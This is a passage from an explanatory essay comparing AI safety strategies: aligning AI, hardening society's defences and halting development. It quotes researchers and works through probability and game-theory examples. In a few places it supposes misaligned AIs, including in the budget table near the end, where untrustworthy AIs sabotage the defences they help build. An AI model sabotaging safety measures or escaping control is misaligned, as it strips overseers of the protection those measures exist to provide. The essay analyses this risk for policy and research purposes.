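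That test does not favour all hardening. GitHub paid to rewrite its own software in a safer language, and Anthropic sells access to models that find flaws. Nielsen admits that defensive work will depend more and more on AI and so will probably strengthen AI companies. His argument is most persuasive for defences with no paying customer, such as securing software libraries maintained by volunteers and protecting against pandemics.

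### Which AIs have to be aligned

Kokotajlo, who insists only that the most powerful AIs be aligned, would give hardening a smaller role. He explains his latest position in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. Asked about terrorists who use AI, he called his approach "basically defensive accelerationism". He would also want models that refuse dangerous requests, with their weights kept private so that terrorists cannot train the refusals away. He still thinks biological weapons may favour the attacker.

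For the strongest AIs, he relies on the AI Futures Project's Plan A, a verified agreement between the United States and China to slow AI progress. According to Axios, the plan would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. Countries would pause in the mid-2030s, when AI outperforms top human experts, and use many honest AIs at that level for alignment research.

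Kokotajlo has estimated how long the world might have to survive without a solution to alignment. He told 80,000 Hours that three months would be nowhere near enough to solve alignment, and that a decade would probably be too short for human researchers alone. A billion honest, expert-level AIs thinking at 100 times human speed might manage it in a few years. To have a 90 per cent chance of surviving ten years, people would need to keep the risk of catastrophe to about 1 per cent a year. Kokotajlo puts the chance of catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent even if governments adopt Plan A.

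Plan A would also have companies publish nearly everything about how they train AI. A commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A* observed that this is to some extent the opposite of hardening against hackers. Keeping the weights secret reduces this conflict, but the published training methods would still help anyone who has enough chips build a similar model.

Tom Davidson gives hardening a larger role. He thinks good defences make it much better for even one company to solve alignment. Suppose five companies are close to the frontier and each has a 30 per cent chance of aligning its AI. If the outcome depends only on the leader, the chance of a good outcome is 30 per cent. If good defences let any one aligned AI keep the others in check, the chance is 1 − 0.7<sup>5</sup>, or 83 per cent. That figure assumes the companies succeed or fail independently. If they all use the same method and it works for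 all of them or none, the chance is again 30 per cent. The company that succeeds also has to stay near the frontier, which Kokotajlo doubts it could do.

Buterin wants alignment, hardening and a slowdown together. He thinks superintelligence would be less dangerous if it arrived in ten years rather than three, and less dangerous still if it arrived in 30. He supports alignment work except where it turns into work on capabilities, an objection close to Nielsen's.

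His objection to helping one well-meaning company win the race also supports keeping a backup, because nobody else could resist that company's AI if it turned out to be misaligned. Backing a single company might lower the first table's 20 per cent chance that alignment fails, but it would push the chance that hardening then fails towards 100 per cent.

### The case for stopping

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, draws a different conclusion from the weakness of both strategies. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of a proposed treaty states that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. *Resources for Chapter 6*, an online supplement to the chapter "We'd Lose" in Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls trying to counter, contain or keep up with superintelligent AIs "a dicey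 affair".

The same multiplication explains why they think not building the AI is a much better option. If alignment and hardening each have a 95 per cent chance of failing, there is about a 90 per cent chance that both fail. Halving either figure would still leave a 45 per cent chance of catastrophe.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, MIRI is pessimistic about defensive acceleration because some weapons, especially biological ones, look much easier to make than to defend against. MIRI accepts that defensive technology might avert some risks, but doubts that this technology would be good enough in every field that matters. It recommends an "Off Switch", the technical and legal means to stop AI development everywhere, followed by a halt that might last decades.

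Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) believe the treaty they propose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would be technically sufficient to hold off superintelligence if countries adopted it today. They acknowledge that the political will does not exist and that advances in AI could make the treaty less effective. The lack of political will is the main practical argument for hardening, because measures such as replacing a utility's passwords do not require China's consent.

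Stopping and hardening also complement each other. A halt would leave existing models in use, so defenders would still face criminals and terrorists. Buterin points out that many technologies that secure hardware could also help inspectors verify a treaty on advanced chips.

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, wants the world to be able to stop AI development. But in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith rejects the idea that safety researchers should give up technical work and campaign almost entirely for restraint. If a pause ends early, people will need whatever alignment and hardening work they have finished.

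### When better defences encourage a race

Hardening could make people less willing to stop by lowering the risk they expect from racing. Carlsmith describes two countries that could each race to superintelligence. Each expects a 50 per cent chance of extinction if it gets there first, 60 per cent if its rival does and 10 per cent if neither races. A country that expects its rival to race has a strong reason to race too, but one that expects its rival to go slowly may prefer to do the same, because racing would raise the risk of extinction by 40 percentage points.

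Hardening can change this choice. Suppose each country values a future that it leads at 100, a shared future at 70 and extinction at 0, and that without hardening the risk of extinction is 50 per cent from racing and 10 per cent from going slowly. If the rival goes slowly, racing is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50 on average and going slowly is worth 0.9 × 70 = 63, so the country goes slowly. If hardening removes 60 per cent of each risk, the risks fall to 20 and 4 per cent. Racing is then worth 80 and going slowly about 67, so both countries race. They now face at least a 20 per cent chance of extinction, compared with 10 per cent without hardening.

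In that example the defences worked as planned. If the countries trusted the defences but the defences did nothing, the race would carry the original risk of 50 to 60 per cent. With these values, hardening would have to remove more than about 83 per cent of the risk to make even a race safer than the slow path originally was.

The effect depends on how badly each country wants to lead. If the countries valued a shared future at 90 instead of 70, they would still go slowly after the hardening, and the risk would fall to 4 per cent. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo said that the fear of emboldening people by partly solving a problem is usually a weak argument. He was discussing whether tools that limit the misuse of personal data would embolden people to collect more of it.

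Hardening can also make restraint easier, which is the idea behind RAND's Rideout strategy. If a country's defences would protect it from a rival's AI, it can more readily develop its own AI slowly and accept the risk that the rival will cheat. A general assurance that the world can cope with misaligned AI makes restraint harder, because winning the race then looks safer.

### Competition for money and experts

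Hardening and alignment compete for some of the same people, mainly in computer security, formal verification and AI research. They compete much less in other fields, since an engineer who installs air filters would not otherwise be studying neural networks. Carlsmith warns that an excessive focus on "provably safe" AI could take effort away from less ambitious methods that are easier to carry out. He would rather put additional resources where they most improve the odds than insist on safety in the worst imaginable case.

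Hardening could use up almost any budget. Nielsen cites estimates that in 2014 the United States spent $273 billion on fire protection and still lost $55 billion to fire. The spending and losses together were about 1.9 per cent of GDP, even though people have understood fire for thousands of years and it cannot plan attacks, as a misaligned AI could.

The first calculation can help divide a budget. Suppose the first $50 million spent on either strategy halves its chance of failure, and the next $50 million spent on the same strategy cuts the remaining chance by a fifth. If the strategies fail independently, the risk from misaligned AI starts at 6 per cent.

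| How people spend $100 million | Risk if the failures are independent | Risk if misaligned AIs would sabotage the defences |
|---|---|---|
| All on alignment | 2.4% | 7.2% |
| All on hardening | 2.4% | 18% |
| Half on each | 1.5% | 9% |

Splitting the money between alignment and hardening works best when they fail independently. In the last column, where the risk starts at 18 per cent, extra defences built by the same untrustworthy AIs add no protection, so alignment is the better investment. But the money could also be spent on making the defences independent, for instance by paying human engineers to write the specifications and different teams to test the result. If that cut hardening's failure rate from 90 to 30 per cent, the risk would fall from 18 to 6 per cent, lower than under any of the three budgets in that column.
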